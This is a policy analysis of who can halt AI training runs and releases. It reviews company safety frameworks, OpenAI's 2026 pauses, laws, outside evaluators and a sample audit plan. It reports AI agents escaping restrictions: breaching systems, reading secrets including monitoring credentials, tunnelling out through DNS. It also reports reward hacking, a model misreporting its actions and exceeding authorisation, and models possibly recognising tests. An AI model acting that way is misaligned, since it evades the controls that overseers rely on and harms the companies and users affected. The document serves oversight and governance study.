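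This rule is good because uncertainty leads to a stop, so nobody has to prove that the danger is real. The time limit also keeps a discussion from turning into permission to continue. The rule's weakness is that it gives the duty to three teams rather than to one person. If the safety engineer wants to pause and the researcher is sure the alarm is false, the published rule doesn't settle whether the safety engineer can pause alone.

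Any OpenAI employee may escalate a concern about a breach of the Preparedness Framework, and the company promises to investigate. But neither the two frameworks nor the August announcement gives a safety employee the power to stop a training run, an internal deployment or a release alone.

### What other companies have promised

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for their most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, found that nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI set both kinds of conditions. xAI set conditions only for halting a release, so it had not committed to stop training a dangerous model.

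The wording also varied in firmness. Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The xAI policy described thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", which does not commit it to using them.

When a condition for halting is met, somebody has to act on it. Meta's "we" could mean the chief executive, a committee or the engineer watching the run. The manuals at South Texas had a similar gap.

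Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a responsible scaling officer, who oversees its safety policy, and a trust that helps to choose its board. These roles alone don't show who can halt training or release, so an auditor would need to ask whether the officer can refuse to approve a training run and whether the chief executive could override a refusal. A trust that acts by choosing directors can influence who runs the company over several years, but it can't halt an agent within an hour.

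Competition may also weaken a company's promise to halt. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's policy has allowed the company to lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer is outpacing it. OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them even though it wants to release its model.

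### How OpenAI's stops of 2026 worked

OpenAI stopped work at least six times between July and September. It described the first four itself in the announcements already mentioned. The last two appear in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) and Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

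| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What raised the concern | What had to happen before work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 20 July | Internal use of a model built for long tasks | Failures that staff saw while using it | New tests, monitoring and user controls |
| July | Research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach | A separate review of each workload |
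| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Test results and expert assessments | The work had to meet the controls |
| Announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned RL run, with no end date | The breach and Astra's test results | For the largest run, smaller trials and more evidence that the model behaves as intended |
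| 25 September | All training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent that got past its internet restrictions | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further security testing |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns during internal testing | Nothing, because OpenAI dropped the release |

OpenAI did not say in its August announcement when the two-week pause began. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the company's first halt to July, after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

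OpenAI wrote "we" in each of its announcements and did not name the person who decided, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement. If Altman, the chief executive, ordered every pause after reading a report, the pauses show that he was willing to act. They would be better evidence of stop-work authority if an engineer had halted a run and Altman had learned about it afterwards.

#### The stop that nobody called in June

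The most useful evidence comes from a test at OpenAI. According to Axios, a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the company's network, but the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop.

They apparently had the authority to stop, since the decision was theirs. But they misjudged how much the fault mattered, as did the inspectors who passed the cables at Vogtle. About a month earlier, another OpenAI team had seen an agent use the message board and had seen agents reach the internet without permission. Anyone who knew all of this had a much stronger case for stopping than someone who saw only the June alert.

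On 19 July, 22 days after the alert, agents exploited a known flaw in a machine beneath their test environment, then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. They could read 956 stored secrets. Axios quotes OpenAI as admitting that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The alert was less clear at the time than it looks now, but pausing one test for a day would have caused little disruption, and a rule to pause when in doubt, like the one OpenAI announced in August, would probably have stopped it.

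Some of those secrets were credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent that can interfere with the monitoring may prevent the alarm that the 30-minute rule depends on. Whoever has the authority to stop a run therefore needs a way to stop it that the agents can't access, such as a separate system that cuts off the run's computing hardware.

#### The run that took two and a half hours to stop

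A real case arose under the August rule on 20 September. OpenAI had asked an agent in a training run to identify the writer of a blog post. The agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that it could still reach the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to pass messages to a public chatbot. It tested the route by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions.

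OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. This led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, the teams missed their own deadline by about two hours.

An automatic stop can make people less likely to act, just as the prospect of a later inspection can on a building site. Reviewers who know that the system halts dangerous runs may assume that a run is safe because it hasn't been halted. The company can address this by telling reviewers that they must stop the run themselves if the automatic stop hasn't worked within, say, five minutes of the alert.

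The agent did little damage, as far as anyone has reported, and OpenAI's response went further than the incident strictly required. It abandoned training that model. Five days later it paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, because its argument that they were safe had assumed that no model could reach the live internet. That was the right extent for the stop, because if one model can get through a gap, every model in the same environment can.

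#### What governs restart

OpenAI's conditions for ending the September pause were that it confirm the gap was closed and attack its own system in further tests. In a separate statement, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An outsider could check the first set of conditions against test records, but nobody can check whether a company is confident, especially without knowing whose confidence counts.

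OpenAI's July restart was more careful than a single decision to resume everything. The company first restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately and gave priority to safety work, much as a site manager might let crews return to one wall at a time. But a long series of small approvals can end with everything running again though no one has judged the overall risk.

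It is also harder to confirm that a fault is gone from a model than from a wall. OpenAI's investigation found that during one training run, agents had sometimes been rewarded for getting around broken tools in unintended ways, which can teach a model to do it again. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a hasty correction may also reinforce bad behaviour or teach a model to deceive. A model that stops attempting something in tests may have learned to recognise when it is being tested. Whoever approves a restart should therefore ask why the behaviour arose as well as whether it has disappeared.

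#### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models in the September pause, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. In internal tests, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it more often went beyond what users had authorised. Researchers raised concerns about both problems, and on 28 September the company announced that it would not release the model.

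Rai reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain explained the decision publicly but did not necessarily make it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designated person decides on releases within its scope.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is good evidence that safety tests can stop the release of a valuable product. The company had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and it announced the decision just before its own developer conference. But Altman described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business, which suggests that management and the researchers agreed. The case doesn't show what would have happened if Altman had wanted to release the model anyway. OpenAI also gave up less than it might have, because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than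 a month earlier and hoped to train the same underlying model further.

#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic was slower to stop. In mid-August it argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

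The two positions are compatible, since a company can consider its current models safe enough and still want more time before training a stronger one. Such a delay is like postponing a pour. It doesn't interrupt a run or overrule anyone already at work, so it is the easiest stop for a company to make. It is weak evidence that an Anthropic employee who saw something alarming at night could halt a run in progress.

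### Should any technical employee be able to halt a run?

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed in 2025 that technical staff, including junior staff, should be able to halt training or release. The proposal concerns a hypothetical project in which the US government takes over the development of the most advanced AI. It cites stop-work authority in construction and the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. Technical staff are likely to notice a dangerous model first, and some of them will be junior.

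Under the proposal, a technical employee who suspects an extreme and imminent risk contacts one designated person, who must carry out the halt. Senior staff take turns in this role and avoid interacting with the model during their turn, in case the model has learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the employee might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the threat seems credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people.

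If nobody below the board resolves the concern, the board would decide whether to resume work or extend the pause. To resume, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. A supermajority of the board would also have to approve several stages before they begin, including pretraining and internal deployment. The project would therefore have hold points as well as a way to stop work between them.

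This arrangement separates the decision to stop from the decision to restart, which companies tend to combine. A junior employee can stop work because doing so requires speed and local knowledge. The board decides whether to restart, since that decision needs a wider view and some distance from the schedule. The inspector's clause for a concrete pour divides the decisions the same way, except that the licensee's duty manager decides whether to restart.

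An employee's order to halt can fail if the designated person is asleep or doubts the employee. The project would need a deputy on every shift and a clear rule that whoever is on duty carries out the order before questioning it. Letting every technical employee halt the project directly would be faster, but an intruder who stole an employee's password could then halt it too.

#### The cost of mistaken stops

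Suppose that a company has 1,000 technical employees and that each of them wrongly halts its main training run once every five years. That makes 200 mistaken stops a year. If each one costs an hour, the company loses 200 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 2.3 per cent. If computing time for the run costs $200,000 an hour, the bill is $40 million. (All these inputs are invented.)

That is a lot of money, but a company that already pays for extensive safeguards may accept it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The two percentages measure different things, but judging by them, mistaken stops of an hour would probably not be the largest cost of safety.

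The result is very different if restarting is slow. If each mistaken stop lasts a day because the right executive is travelling, 200 stops take up 4,800 hours, more than half the year. Managers would then pressure employees not to halt anything, even if the policy allowed it. A company that wants to give many people the power to stop should therefore focus mostly on making well-founded restarts quick. The employee who called the stop, a safety engineer and the run's lead could lift it within the hour if all three agreed it was a mistake.

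Someone could also sabotage the company by halting runs and claiming to be worried about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges this risk and suggests an alternative in which staff can only submit requests to a review team, which must answer quickly. But Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the immediate halt, because nobody can rule out a danger that develops within hours, and because a saboteur could stop a run for only about an hour before a senior person had to approve a longer pause. Repeated halts by one employee would also be easy to notice, and the company could deal with that employee without taking the power away from everyone else.

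#### Competitive pressure

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the proposed government project's thresholds for pausing would be credible because the project would have no domestic rival. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the problem of competition between companies in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*. She said that all the leading developers say they want to build AI the right way, but questioned whether the public can trust them to do so with "a competitor breathing down their neck".

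Competition probably matters little in the first hour of a halt, since no company loses its lead that quickly, but it matters a great deal when the pause has lasted two weeks and the board must decide whether to extend it. In August OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic was arguing that it did not need to pause. A board in that position may well accept a weaker safety case than it would have a year earlier. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify that a model behaves as intended.

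A competitor can relieve some of this pressure by slowing down too. After OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back its strongest new models for the rest of the year, unless a rival caught up. He advised against announcing this because of legal concerns. But the other company can't rely much on an unannounced pause, so it would do less to help a board deciding whether to wait.

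Competition might also discourage staff from using the power to halt work. An engineer who halts a run the week before a rival's launch risks angering colleagues whose pay depends on the company's shares. The proposal would let dissenting employees stay anonymous by having someone else represent them. This may help in a long dispute, but anonymity is difficult to keep when an engineer has just asked for a halt.

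#### What a company could adopt now

The proposal would have helped with only one of OpenAI's two missed opportunities. On 20 September, a reviewer who knew that anyone could halt the run would have had less reason to wait while others worked out whether it should have stopped. On 27 June, the on-call staff decided that no stop was necessary. Wider authority would not have changed their minds, but it might have let somebody else act, such as someone on the team that had seen the message board in May, if that person had heard about the new alert.

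Without a board of technical experts or an act of Congress, a company could let any technical employee pause a training run, a test or an internal deployment for one hour. The employee wouldn't need permission, and the pause would stand even if the concern turned out to be mistaken. An on-call safety lead from outside the research organisation could extend the pause for a day. After that, only a named executive who is not responsible for the model's launch could restart the work, and the executive would have to send written reasons to the board's safety committee while the restart could still be reversed.

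The company would then have to practise stopping a run. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous attacks on its own safeguards. Those attacks can test whether an agent can escape, but not whether the reviewer on duty will stop the run when it does. A drill would take one engineer, one training run and perhaps an hour of computing time.

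## How outsiders can check an AI company's power to stop

A company can run a drill to test whether anyone can halt a dangerous training run, and keep the result to itself. Regulators, investors and customers who want to know whether anyone can therefore depend on what the law requires the company to disclose and on the outsiders the company lets in.

### What the laws require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In one commitment, companies promise to clearly assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them and checking the work, from the board down to operational teams. A company could keep this promise without giving any of those people the power to halt a training run.

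In another part of the code, a company promises to hold back, restrict or withdraw a model if it does not find the model's risks acceptable, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The company itself judges whether the risks are acceptable. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both rules concern a model's availability on the market, so they are poorly suited to models that a company is still testing internally, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

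California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But Perez points out that neither law gives anyone the authority to interrupt that model. The laws also don't require the company to name an employee who can.

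Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that regulators should be able to pause a release when a model crosses a defined threshold. The proposal deliberately excludes training and testing, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audit requirement does not give anyone the power to halt a model, but it could do more for stop-work authority than the other state laws because an auditor can ask who has that power and look for proof. However, if the auditor measures the company only against its own framework, a framework that names nobody with the power to halt a model will pass.

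A government can also stop a model without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the safeguards, and Anthropic called the method narrow and already known. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method. The order worked quickly, but it was an unpublished export-control measure, and outsiders could not check the grounds for it.

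### What a stop needs besides a switch

Perez argues that talk of a "kill switch" hides most of the problem, and distinguishes four aspects of a stop. Technical affordances are what people can physically stop, where and how fast. Interruption authority is who may stop it, and over whose objection. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop. Epistemic standing is whose knowledge counts. For example, a junior engineer's suspicion may be enough, or the head of research may have to share it.

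OpenAI's on-call staff apparently had the authority to stop the test in June 2026 but let it continue, so in these terms their failure was in the trigger.

The four aspects don't cover whether anybody will act. In one of Perez's own examples, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The danger was visible, and nobody needed permission or expertise to press the button.

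#### The survey of 40 instruments

Perez looked for binding stop requirements in 40 laws, standards and company policies and found them in seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's law on AI. Only three provide for stopping a system in operation. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's law requires developers to act after a serious incident, which can include suspending the system, and lets the authorities order a suspension. The EU's act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but doesn't let any public authority use it.

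The count of seven in 40 somewhat understates the law's coverage. Thirteen of the 40 are state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counted separately although they deal with the same problem. Treating them as one entry would give seven in 28, or 25 per cent. The list also includes voluntary standards and company policies, which could hardly contain binding rules. But one of the seven, California's AI Transparency Act, is only loosely about stopping. It requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

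Two American proposals go further. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run as well as a finished model, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents.

Perez also found that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does, but the company published it in a separate announcement. An auditor who reads only the official framework could therefore miss a company's most useful rule.

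On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the US president. It recommends "four layers of controls and audits" at each company: internal controls, an internal team, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Perez found no provision in it for halting, suspending or shutting down anything. A company could therefore have all four layers without giving anyone on duty the authority to stop a run.

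#### The record of 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents using instructions fixed in advance. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

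In 972 of the 1,213 cases, or 80 per cent, nothing interrupted the system while it was doing harm. In most of the other 241, a company, regulator, court or service provider intervened. Automatic cut-offs inside the system interrupted it in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. These cases are the closest equivalent to an inspector who sees a bad pour and says nothing. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had put it in place. Perez classed 506 of these as lacking legal or institutional authority and 126 as lacking the technology. The pattern was reversed for agentic systems, which act over many steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 of those 35 cases.

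The split between 340 and 632 matters most for stop-work authority, but it rests on the weakest part of the method. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

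κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Perez reports a kappa of 0.32 for the two models' agreement on feasibility. With observed agreement of 0.60, this implies chance agreement of about 0.41, so the models agreed only 19 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 59. Perez settled the disagreements under rules fixed beforehand. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so both models had apparently made the same mistake in those five.

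The finding about missing legal authority also depends on Perez's choice, in the instructions, to count deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as a legal gap. Reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible either, and a reader who gave that more weight would classify many cases as technical gaps instead.

The 80 per cent figure is also not an estimate of how often AI companies fail to halt their own models. The database records harms that became public, so it will leave out most pauses that prevented harm. Only 120 of the incidents involved agentic systems, and 81 of those caused physical harm, typically with vehicles or robots. Perez used a version from May 2026, before the Hugging Face breach.

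### What companies have promised outside evaluators

Because the law requires so little, the public depends on evaluators whom the companies invite in. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that leading developers give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. He immediately committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

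Anthropic delivered first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk staff, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) details the terms. Anthropic's employees may talk to the six as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

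No other evaluator has these terms yet. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. An auditor's report is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the auditor's tier.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because an examiner works for a regulator that can act against the bank, while METR can only publish. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that until companies make their commitments firm and public, such audits remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes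 no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to models. This makes METR more independent than a firm that bills its client, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that control its access.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 9 October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Later that month it announced that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had assessed its safety systems in a pilot. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share, according to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

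European law does little to settle how much access is enough. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They also warn that outside evaluators often get too little access, information and time to be rigorous.

### What METR could and could not see

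METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and secrecy caused few problems at first. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on the risk that models would sabotage the company's work and found the redactions justified on balance. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and assessed what Anthropic had removed from the public version. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

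An invited reviewer can also publish criticism of the company. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. METR's objections included the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited.

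The limits of outside checks became much clearer in November. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewing staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged, "We redacted a lot," and that this made the work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and also said the review was separate from the new arrangement for embedded evaluators.

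KSL reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated the acceleration. Someone with only the public version could not have discovered this. But companies have some reason to be careful about what they share. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

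None of the reviews listed in METR's *Updates* is about who can halt a training run. The closest are two three-week tests of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Monitoring matters here because an engineer with full authority to stop a run can't use it if no alarm goes off. Both tests found new weaknesses. According to METR's account of the OpenAI test, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the work began, although it has since extended its monitoring to all of them.

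Outsiders should need less confidential information to check stop-work authority than to measure the pace of research. Records of who ordered a run to stop, how long it took to stop and who restarted it reveal nothing about the model's architecture, so a company would find it hard to justify redacting them.

### Whether staff will talk to evaluators

Even an evaluator with access to a company's offices and systems needs employees to describe what happened during an incident. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026 may have made employees less likely to do so.

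Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason the company gave for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave this reason only verbally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company told her it fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier.

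OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The investigation began after a September news article about the design of its Astra model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR with the breach investigation. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal, whose article the Hindustan Times carried, that it had not approved Signal for this use, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.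 It also said it did not object to Wang's access to the email itself. The three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company may dismiss people who leak its designs, and it has good reasons not to discuss individual employees in public. But its remaining staff can't tell which conduct got their colleagues fired, so the cautious choice is to avoid evaluators altogether. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff like the one at Lake Charles.

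The researchers' letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. A written rule would also help the company by making it easier to tell a real leak from an employee's normal work.

### An audit plan for an invented company

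Calder AI, an invented company with 600 employees, trains agents by reinforcement learning on computers it rents from a cloud provider. Under its policy, the on-call safety engineer "may pause any training run that presents a serious risk". Twelve engineers take turns on call. The board hires an outside auditor for three weeks, and the contract lets the auditor choose whom to interview and which past decision to examine. Calder may redact only trade secrets and personal data from the published report.

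The plan covers the same six conditions as an audit of concrete inspectors, from written rules to whether people obey. It starts with documents:

| Document to request | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|
| On-call instructions, with revision dates | Whether the engineer can pause a run alone, and whether the pause holds during a disagreement |
| List of accounts that can stop or restart a run, or change its monitors | Whether everyone on call can stop a run, and who could silence an alarm |
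| Six months of alerts, with the computers' own activity logs | Alerts that met the conditions for a pause but did not lead to one |
| Restart records | Who approved each restart, on what evidence, and whether approval came first |
| Contract with the cloud provider | Whether the provider will cut off a run at night on the engineer's word |
| Confidentiality rules and leaving agreements | Whether staff can describe an incident to the auditor without breaking a rule |

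Checking the list of accounts may be the quickest way to find a problem. If the 12 engineers share the shifts equally but only seven have an account that can stop a run, then on 42 per cent of shifts (5 ÷ 12) the engineer on duty has the authority but can't use it. Nobody would discover this from reading the policy, though Calder could correct it in an afternoon.

#### Whom to interview

The auditor should interview all 12 safety engineers, since the group is too small to need sampling. The auditor should also interview ten training engineers chosen at random (at least three of whom work nights), the leads of the two largest runs, the head of research, the chief executive, the cloud provider's duty manager and three people who left in the past year. Those who left may speak more freely but may also hold grudges, so the auditor should check their accounts against the logs.

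Before the first interview, Calder's chief executive should write to all staff naming the auditors, the approved ways to contact them and any subjects that are off limits. The message should also promise that nobody will be disciplined for answering honestly within those limits. After what happened at OpenAI, staff could reasonably refuse to talk without that promise.

The auditor gives each safety engineer the same scenario, in which an agent reaches an outside website at two in the morning and the run's lead insists that the alarm is false. The auditor asks the engineers what they would do and what would happen next, and asks the leads what they would do if the engineer ordered a pause anyway. The published report should combine the answers, because in a group of 12, a phrase like "one engineer on the night shift" can identify somebody.

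#### One past decision

The auditor should choose a pause that was expensive or disputed. For example, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back training of its Mythos Preview model in February after finding reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its tasks to earn rewards. It had also frozen some of its training environments in April. According to Perez, the company had disclosed neither action at the time. An auditor would want to know who ordered each action and whether anyone had asked for it earlier.

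At Calder, the auditor picks a run that the company's records describe as "paused by safety" on 11 May. The alert system, staff messages and computer logs give a fuller account:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22.10 | A monitor reports an agent writing files outside its permitted storage |
| 22.18 | The safety engineer acknowledges the alert |
| 22.31 | The engineer orders a pause in the team's chat |
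| 22.34 | The run's lead asks to wait until the system next saves a copy of the model |
| 23.20 | The run stops |
| 07.05 | The lead restarts the run |
| 09.40 | The head of safety approves the restart |

The company's description is true but leaves out two failures. The run continued for 49 minutes after the order. Calder saves a copy every 15 minutes, so the lead's reason explains the delay only until 22.49 at the latest, which leaves at least 31 minutes unexplained. The run then resumed two hours and 35 minutes before anyone approved the restart.

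The auditor should question the engineer and the lead separately. The engineer may have agreed to the delay after looking at the files and finding them harmless, or may have been one of the five without a suitable account and had to wait for the lead to stop the run.

#### One rehearsal

For the rehearsal, the auditor picks a medium-sized run that costs $5,000 an hour. The chief executive, the head of security and the cloud provider agree to the exercise, and the system saves a copy of the model beforehand. The run's lead is the only person on duty who knows about the exercise. At two in the morning, the auditor feeds the monitor a false alert based on the one from May, and the lead asks the engineer to wait.

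The auditor records when the engineer orders the stop, when the model produces its last output, when the last agent's program ends and when the last outside connection closes. These times can differ because stopping a model does not cancel instructions its agents have already issued, and the agents' programs may run on other servers. A "paused" status on a screen is therefore not enough evidence that everything has stopped.

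The lead then tries to restart the run without approval, which the system should block. After the run resumes with approval, the auditor disables the engineer's usual login to simulate an agent taking it over, and asks for a second stop. The engineer now has to phone the cloud provider and persuade its duty manager to cut off the run.

Calder and the auditor should agree on the pass marks beforehand, for example an order within ten minutes of the alert and a complete stop within five more. If the exercise takes two hours, it costs $10,000 in computing time. The auditor should tell the engineer it was a rehearsal as soon as it ends, and Calder should require staff to treat every later alert as real. Otherwise the next engineer to see an alert may assume it is another test.
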